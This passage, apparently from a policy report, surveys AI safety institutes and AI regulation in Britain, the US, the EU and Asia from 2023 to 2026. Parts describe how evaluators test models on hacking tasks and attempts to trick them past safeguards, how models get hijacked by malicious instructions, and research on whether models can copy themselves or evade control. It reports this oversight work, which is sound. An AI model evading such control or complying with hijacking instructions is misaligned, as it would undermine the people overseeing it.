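Testers start with a harm, such as a cyberattack on a company, and work out what a model would need to do to cause it. The model might have to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits the flaw, and move from one computer to the next. For each step, the testers build a task with an answer they can check. They might hide a code phrase on a practice server with a known weakness, give the model the tools a human hacker would have, and see whether it retrieves the phrase. Because a model can succeed once by luck, they run the task many times. They then compare the success rate with that of human experts or older models.

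Biology is harder to test, because it would be dangerous to check whether a model's recipe for a pathogen works. Testers instead ask the model questions that only specialists can answer, or have experts grade its plans. They also test a model's safeguards by trying to trick it into helping with something it should refuse, and recording how much effort that takes.

Britain's AI Security Institute does much of this with Inspect, its own software, which it released to the public in April 2024. Inspect lets testers give a model tools, hold long exchanges with it and have a second model grade the answers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes now use it, as do evaluators in the United States.

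In a 2026 evaluation, Britain's AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of closed and *open-weight* models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and strip out its safeguards. The institute tested both kinds on cyber tasks and measured how much earlier closed models had reached the level of the best open ones. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

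This result affects how useful the institute can be. Suppose the institute finds that a closed model can break into hospital networks, and the developer responds with better safeguards. If the trend holds, an open-weight model with the same ability will be available within about half a year, and no developer can recall it. Testing before release then mostly gives hospitals time to repair their systems.

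Tests can also understate the danger. A model that fails a task might have passed with better tools or more attempts, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success.

### When a developer refuses

The British institute has no power to demand models or documents from a company, delay a release or fine anyone. If a developer refuses access, the testers can wait for the release and then use the product as any customer could. They can tell ministers, or publish what they find. They need no permission to test open-weight models, but can usually examine them only once everyone else can.

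For almost three years this hardly mattered, because the large American developers cooperated. Then on 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two versions of GPT-6. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the British testers until American agencies had finished their review. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The White House wanted to ensure that American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

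The Trump administration withdrew the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) calls this a softer stance on international safety work. On 12 October, when customers had been using the new models for nearly three weeks, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing them. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says this followed work with the developers and the US government.

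In April 2024 the British and American institutes had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. The episode showed that the agreement meant little once the White House had other priorities. It also exposed a weakness that a more cooperative company could not have fixed, because a foreign government had refused.

British ministers had turned down chances to give the institute legal powers. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether they planned to do so. The minister Feryal Clark replied that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation" and that regulators should deal with most systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd said much the same about point-of-use regulation that October. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a page that collects parliamentary questions, records both answers. The approach was the same as in 2018 and left the same gap for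 general-purpose models.

The answer became less firm in 2026. Narayan told Reuters that he would consider compulsory testing if it began to seem useful, according to IT Pro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. In October the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

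A month later a House of Commons committee listed ten gaps in British AI safety law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) observed that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wanted powers to access models and stop releases. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, nevertheless rejected a law requiring independent tests, arguing that Britain might lose access to technology developed abroad if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). His position is consistent with the October clause, because a power to inspect when ministers choose is weaker than a rule that every model must pass a test.

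Reynolds has a point, since a developer caught between a British law and a White House request would probably obey the White House and launch late in Britain. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted the EU's rules rather than give up the European market. Britain has a smaller market, so its ministers are taking a bigger chance than the EU did. This is a clear example of an economic concern holding back a response to frontier risk. It is poor evidence of path dependence, though, because the concern comes from Britain's reliance on foreign models and would exist even without a 2018 strategy.

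There is also a safety argument against giving testers enforcement powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes making the UK's AI safety institute a regulator. Companies may be less willing to show unfinished work to people who can punish them, and scientists may not want to spend their time on compliance cases. Parliament could avoid these problems by giving the enforcement powers to another body and leaving testing with the safety institute.

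### From "Safety" to "Security"

The British institute changed its name on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

| | **Founding mandate, 2023** | **Since February 2025** |
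|---|---|---|
| **Models** | The most advanced, open or closed | The same |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | Included | Included, and now the main public justification |
| **Loss of control** | Included; tests of autonomous systems by 2024 | Included, as research on alignment, control and autonomy |
| **Bias and misinformation** | A stated subject of research | Bias and freedom of speech dropped; research on how AI influences people continues |
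| **Crime** | Part of misuse in general | A separate team for criminal misuse |
| **Power over companies** | None | None |

Critics saw a retreat but disagreed about what the institute was retreating from. Kraus points to the decision to stop work on bias. The Atlantic Council's *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) describes a move away from existential risk. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was worried about the UK institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* took this as a sign that the government was more interested in using frontier models for defence, and warned that those models bring security weaknesses of their own. GovInsider's headline, *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, gives the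 same general impression.

The critics are right about bias, and Kyle's department was fairly open about it. Their claim about existential risk is weaker. The AI Security Institute still studies whether models can copy themselves, do their own AI research or evade attempts to control them, and in May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. Its work on frontier risk kept growing after the renaming, and its technical staff have more than tripled since 2024.

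The "security" label may have helped the work survive. At the Paris summit the same week, US Vice President JD Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety". "Security" was easier to defend to Washington, and to a British government that wanted growth. Ministers at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, that understanding AI would keep people safe and make them "the first to benefit" from the prosperity it would bring.

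### The American institute gets a second client

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to their models before and after release. Late that year, it and its British counterpart jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1. The institute remained in place after President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

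| | **AI Safety Institute, 2023** | **CAISI, 2025** |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks** | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| **Developers** | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| **Guidelines** | Safety, testing and the labelling of AI-generated content | Mainly the security of AI systems |
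| **Foreign models** | No special task | Compare them with American ones and look for backdoors |
| **Other governments** | Develop shared testing methods | Share methods, and resist foreign rules that burden American companies |

The first three rows of this table look much like the British case, where the mandate narrowed but the core tests stayed the same. The last two rows show a larger change. Kraus quotes the new task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A body with that task now in a sense serves American companies as well as the American public.

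In September 2025, CAISI published its first well-known work since the change, a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It found DeepSeek's models less capable, more expensive for similar results, and much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. The hijacking result is safety research that any of these institutes might have published, but Lutnick presented the whole comparison as proof of American leadership.

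So the American change was a partial retreat. The testing of frontier models continued, but public safety and individual rights were no longer priorities alongside national security. The institute also acquired a commercial duty that could conflict with its findings, for example if CAISI discovered a serious danger in an American model that a foreign regulator had strong reason to know about.

### The other eight, and Germany

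Most of the remaining institutes are much smaller, and several are new names for cooperation between existing organisations.

| | **Founded** | **Home** | **Money or staff** | **Link to the first wave** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | November 2023 | Science ministry | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | None; it grew out of the 2023 taskforce |
| **United States** | November 2023 | Commerce Department, in its measurement agency | Up to $10 million for 2024 | The agency had duties under the AI law of 2020 |
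| **EU** | January 2024 | European Commission | 36 staff to evaluate models in mid-2026 | The Commission also ran the 2018 plan |
| **Japan** | February 2024 | IT promotion agency, under the economy ministry | A secretariat in that agency | Works with the three ministries' research centres |
| **Singapore** | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the host centre | None; the centre dates from 2022 |
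| **Canada** | November 2024 | Industry department | C$50 million over five years | CIFAR runs its programme for academic research |
| **South Korea** | November 2024 | State electronics institute, under the science ministry | About 30 researchers planned | The same ministry led the 2018 strategy |
| **India** | January 2025 | IT ministry | A share of ₹20 crore (about $2.5 million) | None; NITI Aayog has no part in it |
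| **France** | January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Staff of existing bodies | INRIA is a member |
| **China** | February 2025 | A network of universities and laboratories | Members' own researchers | Members include laboratories that grew with state support after 2017 |

The institutes have similar names but different mandates. The Japanese institute mostly writes guides for companies on how to evaluate and red-team their own systems. Singapore's does technical research on trustworthy AI, including how well models behave in Asian languages. The Indian institute works through a group of universities, and much of its work concerns bias, deepfakes and Indian conditions, which is closer to the goal of "AI for All" than to frontier risk. South Korea's is closer to the British model and studies misuse and loss of control.

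China's institute differs from the others. The China AI Safety and Development Association brings together Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, an academy linked to the industry ministry and several other organizations. It represents Chinese researchers abroad but does not regulate AI companies. China's internet regulator has that power, so the association is a poor guide to how strict China is.

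Germany had no AI safety institute when other governments formed a network of them in 2024. The German Aerospace Center has an Institute for AI Safety and Security, but it works on making AI reliable in areas such as transport. The Federal Office for Information Security studies attacks on AI systems, and the EU's AI Office covers frontier models for all member states, including Germany.

None of the national institutes began with the power to force a developer to do anything, and Britain's, which has Europe's most experienced testers, still has no such power. The EU's AI Office has powers under the AI Act, but it is short of testers. It has about a third as many people to evaluate models as Britain's institute has technical staff.

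In Canada and France, the organisations that ran the first strategies, CIFAR and INRIA, took on the new safety work, and in Japan the old research centres help with it (see the last column of the table). This may reflect path dependence, since money and habits from the first wave seem to have made these institutes easier to set up. The first wave also gave them an academic character. CIFAR, for example, has experience funding professors but has never inspected a company. Britain, which started afresh with investors and people from AI companies, built the strongest laboratory, but it is only one case and it also spent much more money.

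### A small share of a large budget

Every government whose figures allow a comparison spent far more on growth.

- **Britain:** UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. At £400 million a year, this is six times the institute's budget.
- **United States:** Congress had authorised almost $1 billion a year for AI at the National Science Foundation alone, about a hundred times what it set aside for the institute in 2024.
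- **Singapore:** the host centre's S$50 million compares with more than S$1 billion over five years for AI computing, talent and industry in the 2024 budget.
- **India:** the national AI programme of 2024 had ₹4,563 crore for computing and ₹20 crore for everything under "safe and trusted AI", a ratio of more than 200 to 1.

As with Canada's 2%, the ratios alone are weak evidence. The British institute can probably do its job on a sixth of the research funder's AI budget, but an Indian institute with a share of $2.5 million cannot test frontier models seriously, however much the country spends on computing.

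In October 2026 the British Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute, twice the £60 million that the same package added to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies. It also promised £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justifies the spending partly by growth, arguing that the country will realise the economic opportunities of AI only if its infrastructure can withstand attacks, and that protection gives investors the confidence to build in Britain.

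The same reasoning now extends to the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like it to help British companies that test and certify AI, an industry the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The Commons committee hopes Britain will export such services, and its first argument for tougher law is that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. The House of Lords said much the same in 2018. In Hall's terms, the institutes look like a second-order change. However, the British institute has also worked on loss of control over AI, which commercial aims alone would not explain.

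### The network drops "safety" too

At the Seoul summit, the institutes agreed to cooperate, and they held their first meeting as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which chaired the network. India and China did not join. Australia and Kenya joined without having an institute.

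Their first practical project was to run the same tests on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. None of these is a severe harm, but the exercise addressed a problem that governments need to solve before they can share a safety standard. Small differences in how testers phrase a question or mark an answer can change a model's score, so two governments might reach different verdicts on the same model only because they tested it differently. Later rounds covered more languages and then AI agents, including whether agents leak private data or help with cyberattacks.

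The network survived Trump's return to office, but in December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name described the joint tests fairly well. It also made it easier for the United States to stay, because members could accept it without taking a position on whether AI was dangerous.

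Much of the useful cooperation happens between pairs of institutes. Britain has agreements with Canada and, since May 2026, with Australia, whose new body kept the name AI Safety Institute. These agreements let testers exchange methods and results. Testers still need access to the models, though, and nearly all the companies that could give Britain that access are American.

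## 2025: The turn from safety to growth in the United States, Britain and the EU

Between 13 January and 11 February 2025, the British government published a plan to spread AI through the whole economy, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, and the European Commission announced that it would drop a proposed law to help people harmed by AI win compensation. At a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told world leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In November the Commission proposed delaying much of the AI Act. Of these steps, only Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed an existing legal duty from developers of frontier models.

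### Britain's plan for opportunity

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) after Labour ministers asked him for advice in July 2024. Its 50 recommendations cover the foundations of AI (computing, data, talent and regulation), the use of AI in public services and business, and support for British AI companies. Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to “mainline AI into the veins” of the economy, according to City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026).

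Ministers accepted all 50 recommendations, but had reservations about creating a copyright-cleared set of British media for training models and about reforming immigration to attract talent. Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) notes that the government described the plan as less about safety than about productivity, growth and cheaper public services.

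This was a real change of emphasis, but authority over AI had hardly changed hands. Clifford had helped to organise the Bletchley summit for Rishi Sunak, and the plan recommended that ministers keep supporting the AI Safety Institute. The government still did not introduce its promised bill on frontier models.

In January 2026, UK ministers reported in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* that they had met 38 of the plan's 50 commitments. Government figures published with the report put public computing capacity at 21 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second), up from 2 a year earlier, with a target of 420 by 2030. The figures also include £68 billion of pledged investment. The government committed £2 billion of public money to computing and up to £500 million to a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British companies. In June 2025 it revived a supercomputer in Edinburgh that it had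 cancelled ten months earlier.

Ministers made slower progress on regulation. Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) found that they had met only half of the recommendations in that area. Much of the unfinished work was about getting products to market, for example through "sandboxes" in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, so the delay is weak evidence that safety was neglected.

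### What the repeal of Biden's order removed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed a replacement that told agencies to review what they had done under the old order and undo anything that hindered American leadership in AI. It also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

The main loss from the repeal of Biden's order was the duty to report. The order had required companies to give the government red-team results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The repeal came just as the first models were reaching that threshold. In February the company xAI released Grok 3, which the research group Epoch AI estimates exceeded it, and xAI did not have to give the government its results.

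Trump reversed less of Biden's AI policy than either president's speeches suggest. He removed most of the safety measures Biden had added, but the growth programmes continued as before, so the economic framing stayed in place.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, arguing that AI is “far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage” (quoted in Kraus). It asked the Commerce Department to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. Kraus connects this request to some Republicans' belief that “AI safety” was often a polite name for left-wing social policy.

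That suspicion did not extend to work on the risks of weapons and hacking. The plan called for the renamed American safety institute to test frontier models for national-security risks, for research on how to understand and control AI systems, and for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. This work fell to officials and scientists, and developers could still refuse to give the government access to their models.

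### Two refusals in Paris

France called its meeting of 10–11 February the AI Action Summit. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the EU would mobilise €200 billion. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

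The United States and Britain gave different reasons for refusing to sign the statement. Vance warned that restrictions on AI would mean “paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations”. British officials said that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Taken at face value, that was a request for more attention to severe harm. But British ministers also had good reason to stay close to a new American president, so the explanation may have been partly a pretext. The statement contained little about frontier risk, so a government's refusal to sign it shows little about its view of that risk.

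The Group of Seven's Statement on AI for Prosperity, from its June summit in Alberta, Canada, is better evidence of a change in tone. Kraus points out that the word "safety" does not appear in it. The leaders promised to spread the use of AI, meet its demand for energy, and help small firms move “from uncertainty to opportunity”. They worried mainly about strain on electricity grids and about some people or countries being excluded from the technology. They did not mention deepfake fraud or AI-assisted biological weapons.

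But the leaders did not withdraw the Hiroshima code of 2023. In February 2025 the OECD began collecting public reports from companies on how they follow it.

### Did the G7 come full circle?

In the Lawfare article that points out the missing word, Kraus argues that G7 leaders and ministers were enthusiastic about AI from 2016 to 2018, worried about it after ChatGPT, and returned to a focus on prosperity in 2025. Kraus finds the same turn elsewhere. AI companies promised at the Munich Security Conference in 2024 to protect elections from AI, and nobody replaced the pledge when it expired. NATO decided in 2025 that its members should adopt new technologies within 24 months and accept some extra risk in doing so.

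Kraus's own quotations suggest that the G7 leaders' 2025 statement put less emphasis on risk than the texts of the first wave. In 2018 the leaders had promised to encourage industry to deal with safety, security, bias and misuse.

Kraus names several causes:

- **The Trump administration:** it lobbied against the AI Act, threatened tariffs over foreign rules on American technology companies, and distrusted international agreements in general.
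- **Rivalry with China:** the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Nvidia's shares suffered record losses.
- **Industry lobbying:** Mistral pressed for lighter rules, and so did much richer technology companies.
- **Success:** OpenAI's yearly revenue passed $10 billion, Ukraine used AI-assisted drones to great effect, and polls in France and Germany found people more optimistic about AI products than in 2022.
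- **Fear of falling further behind:** the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China 15%, which left little for everyone else.

Trump's return explains the repeal in Washington, but in Europe it probably sped up a shift that had already begun. Labour ministers commissioned Clifford's plan before the American election and published it a week before Trump took office. As Kraus says, France was already questioning the EU's liability directive by then. EU leaders had asked for simpler rules in October 2024.

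Kraus also admits exceptions, but considers them increasingly unusual. American states kept passing AI laws, standards bodies kept writing guidance on testing, the safety institutes ran joint tests, and Britain and China held their first dialogue on AI. Governments also kept paying for scientific reviews of the risks, such as the International AI Safety Report.

Kraus's list leaves out the largest measure, the EU's legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025, nine days before the article appeared. Everything on the list except the state laws was voluntary or advisory. The article is therefore more persuasive about governments' joint statements than about developers' obligations.

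### Brussels: more chips and fewer rules

The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 proposed up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and a law to help triple Europe's data-centre capacity. The Commission expected the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". It presented general AI as a goal, whereas British ministers had written about it in 2021 as a long-term risk. In October, the Apply AI strategy directed about €1 billion from existing programmes to the use of AI in industry and public services, and asked organisations to consider AI first when solving problems.

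The Commission also cut back its plans for regulation. Its liability directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped people harmed by AI to prove their claims. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic tool, for example, may have to prove that the developer was at fault and that the fault caused the injury, which is hard when only the developer can see how the tool works. Under the directive, courts could have ordered developers to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed the causal link. The Commission put the proposal on its withdrawal list on 11 February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised product liability directive, which treats software as a product and covers goods sold from 9 December 2026, gives victims of physical harm another way to claim, but it does not help someone whom a hiring program has discriminated against.

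Sweden's prime minister asked for a pause in the AI Act's rollout, and in July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to its rules on high-risk uses and general-purpose models. A European Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause. But on 19 November the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed one for high-risk uses. An "omnibus" is a law that amends several others at once.

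### What became of the Omnibus

The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once technical standards were ready, with a final deadline for each group. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates and reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved the changes on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

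| | **AI Act before** | **After the Omnibus** |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit** | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| **High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices** | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| **Machinery** | Directly under the Act | Under machinery law, with matching AI rules due by 2 August 2028 |
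| **Marking of AI-generated content** | From 2 August 2026 | The same for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on sale |
| **Staff knowledge of AI** | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it, with no guaranteed level |
| **Sexual deepfakes without consent, and child abuse material** | No specific ban | Ban on AI systems for making them, from 2 December 2026 |
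| **General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk** | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay will have effects after the new dates pass. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

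Other parts of the law are stricter. The AI Office became the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. For these systems, it can enter company premises, copy records, and charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the company refuses to cooperate. Legislators also urged the Commission to give the AI Office enough staff, but only in the preamble, which is not binding.

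Officials gave two reasons for the delay. The first, according to the regulation's preamble, was practical: standards and national authorities were late, so companies would have faced duties without knowing how to meet them. The second was growth. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Cypriot minister called the regulation “another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union”. The Commission had proposed ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals to cars. Much of the pressure on the AI Act thus came from a general campaign against regulation, which would probably have reached AI whatever the EU had written about it in 2018.

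The United States, Britain and the EU all weakened protections against everyday harms such as bias more than they weakened work on the most dangerous models. The EU delayed its high-risk rules, which protect people such as job applicants and borrowers, but kept the duties on frontier developers on schedule. This doesn't prove that the EU ranks severe harm above growth. An official who cared only about European growth might have made the same choice, because the high-risk rules apply to a great many European firms, while the systemic-risk rules apply to a handful of mostly American ones. The code of practice for general-purpose models was also ready, while the standards for the high-risk rules were not.

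A second proposal from the same package, on data and privacy, has not yet been agreed. The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026. They would let companies train AI on personal data if they have a "legitimate interest", though people could object, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. They rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but privacy was not Germany's only concern, as its complaints included the lack of an impact assessment and details of the rules on cookies. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that talks will begin only then.

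### A turn, or more of the same?

Kraus sees a pivot, but Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, see “a gradual evolution rather than a rupture”. They coded the expert group's ethics guidelines of 2019, the AI Act of 2024 and the code of practice of 2025 for the future promised, the risks named and the people made responsible. They found the same belief in all three texts, that AI is good for nearly every part of society and that experts can manage its risks. The expert group already wanted “responsible competitiveness” in 2019. On their reading, the Omnibus accelerated a change that was already under way in the EU.

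Oleart and Flores Moleón did find some change. The 2019 group gave weight to the environment and to public participation, while the code turns trust into a matter of reports and audits. The contrast partly reflects the kinds of text being compared, since a technical code reads more drily than ethical guidelines, and Oleart and Flores Moleón acknowledge that the three texts are not equivalent.

Their evidence is good on what the EU believed but less helpful on what it did. The belief in AI's benefits persisted while the law changed a great deal, from advice that any company could ignore in 2019 to a duty backed by fines in 2024. Kraus describes how much governments talked about risk, which can rise and fall while that belief stays the same. The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do, though the Omnibus fits neither perfectly. It did not weaken the frontier duties, as a turn away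 from safety should have, and it gave the AI Office the right to search the big technology companies' premises, which a steady drift towards those companies would be unlikely to produce.

### Old aims, new means

| | **First strategy** | **Plans of 2025** |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Priority for AI research, fewer regulatory barriers, apprenticeships | Fewer barriers again, faster permits for data centres, more electricity, exports of American AI |
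| **Britain** | Fellowships, investment funds, data trusts | Twentyfold growth in public computing, zones for data centres, a Sovereign AI Unit |
| **EU** | Research networks, innovation hubs, ethical guidelines | Gigafactories, more data centres, adoption by industry, simpler rules |

Growth, talent and the wider use of AI all returned as aims in 2025, though "talent" had changed meaning in some places. American officials wanted researchers, but also electricians and technicians to build data centres. In Britain, the search for foreign talent was complicated by the politics of immigration, one of two subjects on which ministers hedged.

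Computing power went from a minor concern to a central one. Trump's 2019 order had asked agencies to give AI projects priority on government computers, but it did not treat the supply of chips or electricity as a limit on national success, which by 2025 it obviously was. On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump signed an order to speed up environmental permits for data centres. Kraus quotes Trump's promise to add “at least as much electric capacity as China”.

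In 2018, Western officials usually worried about China as one competitor among several. By 2025, rivalry with China had become a standard argument in Washington against regulation. Britain's aims were more modest. Its technology minister, Liz Kendall, said in January 2026 that the country “shouldn’t try to outrun the US or China” on data centres and spoke instead of securing its own sovereign capabilities, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

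Sovereignty was a largely new aim for Britain, and one on which the EU spent much more than it had in 2018. It is awkward to pursue because a "sovereign" data centre in Essex or Bavaria still runs mostly on American chips, so building more of them increases dependence on a supply that the American government could withhold. But the same computers can also be used for safety research, as they are by the British institute's testers, so in Britain at least, some of the money for competitiveness also paid for the study of frontier risk.

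## 2023–2026: Laws and plans in Japan, South Korea, China, India and Singapore

South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024 and Japan's passed one in May 2025, just as governments in Washington, London and Brussels were returning to growth as an aim of AI policy. Both laws mainly promote AI. China had by then been regulating chatbots for well over a year, mostly for their political content. India told companies in March 2024 to get permission before releasing unreliable models, then dropped the requirement two weeks later. Singapore has mostly relied on voluntary tests.

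### Japan: a promotion law, then a plan for penalties

Politicians in Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party published their first response to ChatGPT in April 2023. A year later, the party's *AI White Paper 2024* called that response the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI and set a new goal of making Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. Its chapter on competitiveness comes first, followed by the one on safety.

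For a few months Japan looked likely to regulate frontier models. In February 2024 volunteers from a ruling-party working group, mostly lawyers, drafted a proposal for governing AI by law. They observed that Europe, the United States and China were moving towards binding rules on frontier models. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the government as favouring strong regulation in early 2024. But in December, according to Jiji Press, a government panel concluded that the law should cover only what companies could not be expected to do voluntarily.

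The AI Promotion Act followed on 28 May 2025. An official outline on Japanese Law Translation, the government's translation service, gives two reasons for the law: Japan was lagging behind in AI, and many citizens were worried about the technology. The service's translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), deals mostly with the first. Article 3 aims to make Japan's AI industry more competitive internationally. Its short list of possible harms includes crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement "and other issues".

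Under Article 7, businesses must cooperate with government policy and should try to use AI actively. This amounts to a mild legal duty to adopt AI, and companies have no specific duty to test it. The government can study harmful cases and give guidance or advice (Article 16), but the Act contains no fines.

The Act also created an AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including every other minister. Japan's "control tower" of 2017 had been a council of business leaders, university presidents and heads of research bodies. Authority over AI therefore moved from that council up to the cabinet, which on Hall's test could indicate a change of goals, but the goal stayed the same. The cabinet's first plan under the Act, the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2025), repeated the "AI-friendly" slogan and presented AI as an answer to population decline, weak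 investment and stagnant wages. The 2017 roadmap had also tied industrial use of AI to social problems.

The plan's list of risks ran from hallucination to cyberattacks, and ministers promised to double the safety institute's staff and revise the plan about once a year. They revised it within seven months, and their view of the risks had already changed. The July revision, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), warns of AI agents that find weaknesses in a computer system and attack it on their own. It calls for the institute to evaluate "highly capable frontier AI" for threats to national security and puts the Act itself up for review.

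A Cabinet Office working group began that review on 28 October 2026 and had an outline three weeks later. Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a small Japanese news site, reported it in detail.

| | **Act of May 2025** | **Outline of November 2026** |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks** | Crime, data leaks, copyright infringement | Cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI |
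| **Who has duties** | Any business that uses AI | Providers of highly capable AI with a certain level of use in Japan, including foreign ones |
| **Duties** | To cooperate with policy | To take safety measures and report serious harm |
| **Government powers** | Study, guidance, advice | Demands for information, recommendations, orders |
| **Penalties** | None | For ignoring a demand or an order |

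A company that released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards would break its duty, but it would be penalized only if it then refused to report or to obey. Enforcement would depend heavily on officials, who would first have to notice the problem. The outline does fix an existing weakness, as some companies had refused to cooperate when the government investigated under Article 16. It leaves open how capable a model must be to fall under the rules and how large the penalties would be.

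The working group gave an unusually clear official description of layering. It wrote that there was "no need to change" the policy of promoting AI to strengthen competitiveness, and that regulating development or use as such would be inappropriate.

Concern about competitiveness may even have made the new duties easier to accept. SB Intuitions, the AI subsidiary of the telecoms group SoftBank, told the working group that the rules would unfairly burden domestic companies if they did not also apply to foreign services. Google argued against any duties before release, while Anthropic's Japanese branch supported binding rules for frontier developers. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report, describes the cybersecurity duty as apparently aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, American companies would bear most of the cost.

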